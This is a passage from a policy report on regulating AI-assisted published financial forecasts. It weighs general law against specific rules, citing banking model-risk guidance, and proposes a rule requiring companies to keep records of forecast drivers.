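| Singapore's AI guidelines | Financial institutions | Proposed in November 2025 |

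A private software company is therefore mainly subject to directors' duties and its loan agreement. It can voluntarily adopt the banking guidance or COSO's, but nobody will examine its compliance with either.

### General law or specific rules

One argument for leaving forecasts to general law is that the reasonable-basis test already applies to any unsupported number, whether a sales manager or a model produced it. A rule about AI would also have to define which forecasts it covered, which is difficult when an analyst may use a chatbot for one assumption out of five. Companies might respond to such a rule by not disclosing their use of AI.

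Regulators also have reason to be cautious about writing detailed rules for technology that changes so fast. The law firm Davis Polk reports that the 2011 banking guidance was widely viewed as too prescriptive but unclear in key areas. Sullivan & Cromwell describes the guidance that replaced it as a shift toward flexible principles. The OCC expects to update its own framework regularly.

An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, takes the opposing view. It accepts that the 2011 guidance was a poor fit for language models, but argues that the agencies should not have removed it without a replacement. Examiners will still ask banks how they test generative AI, and the guidance doesn't tell banks how to answer. The article also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance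 was in effect a rule. The OCC's framework has since filled part of the gap, but it is not binding and covers only the banks the OCC supervises.

The strongest argument for specific rules on published forecasts is that general law works only if someone can find out how the company arrived at its number. A language model makes it easy to produce a precise figure with no record of its origin, and the US safe harbor protects an officer who didn't ask where the figure came from better than one who did. Companies that use the same few models may also publish the same mistake at once, and investors might take the agreement as evidence that the forecasts are right.

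General law seems adequate for deciding whether a forecast was reasonable, but not for ensuring that the evidence exists. A narrow rule could fix much of this by requiring any company that publishes a forecast to keep a record of its main drivers, the source of each and the person who approved it. The rule would not need to mention AI, and it would also cover a sales manager's guess. It would cost a company with five drivers close to the $3,000 a year estimated earlier. The SEC could check compliance by looking in the record for a source for the 6%, without having to prove what anyone knew.
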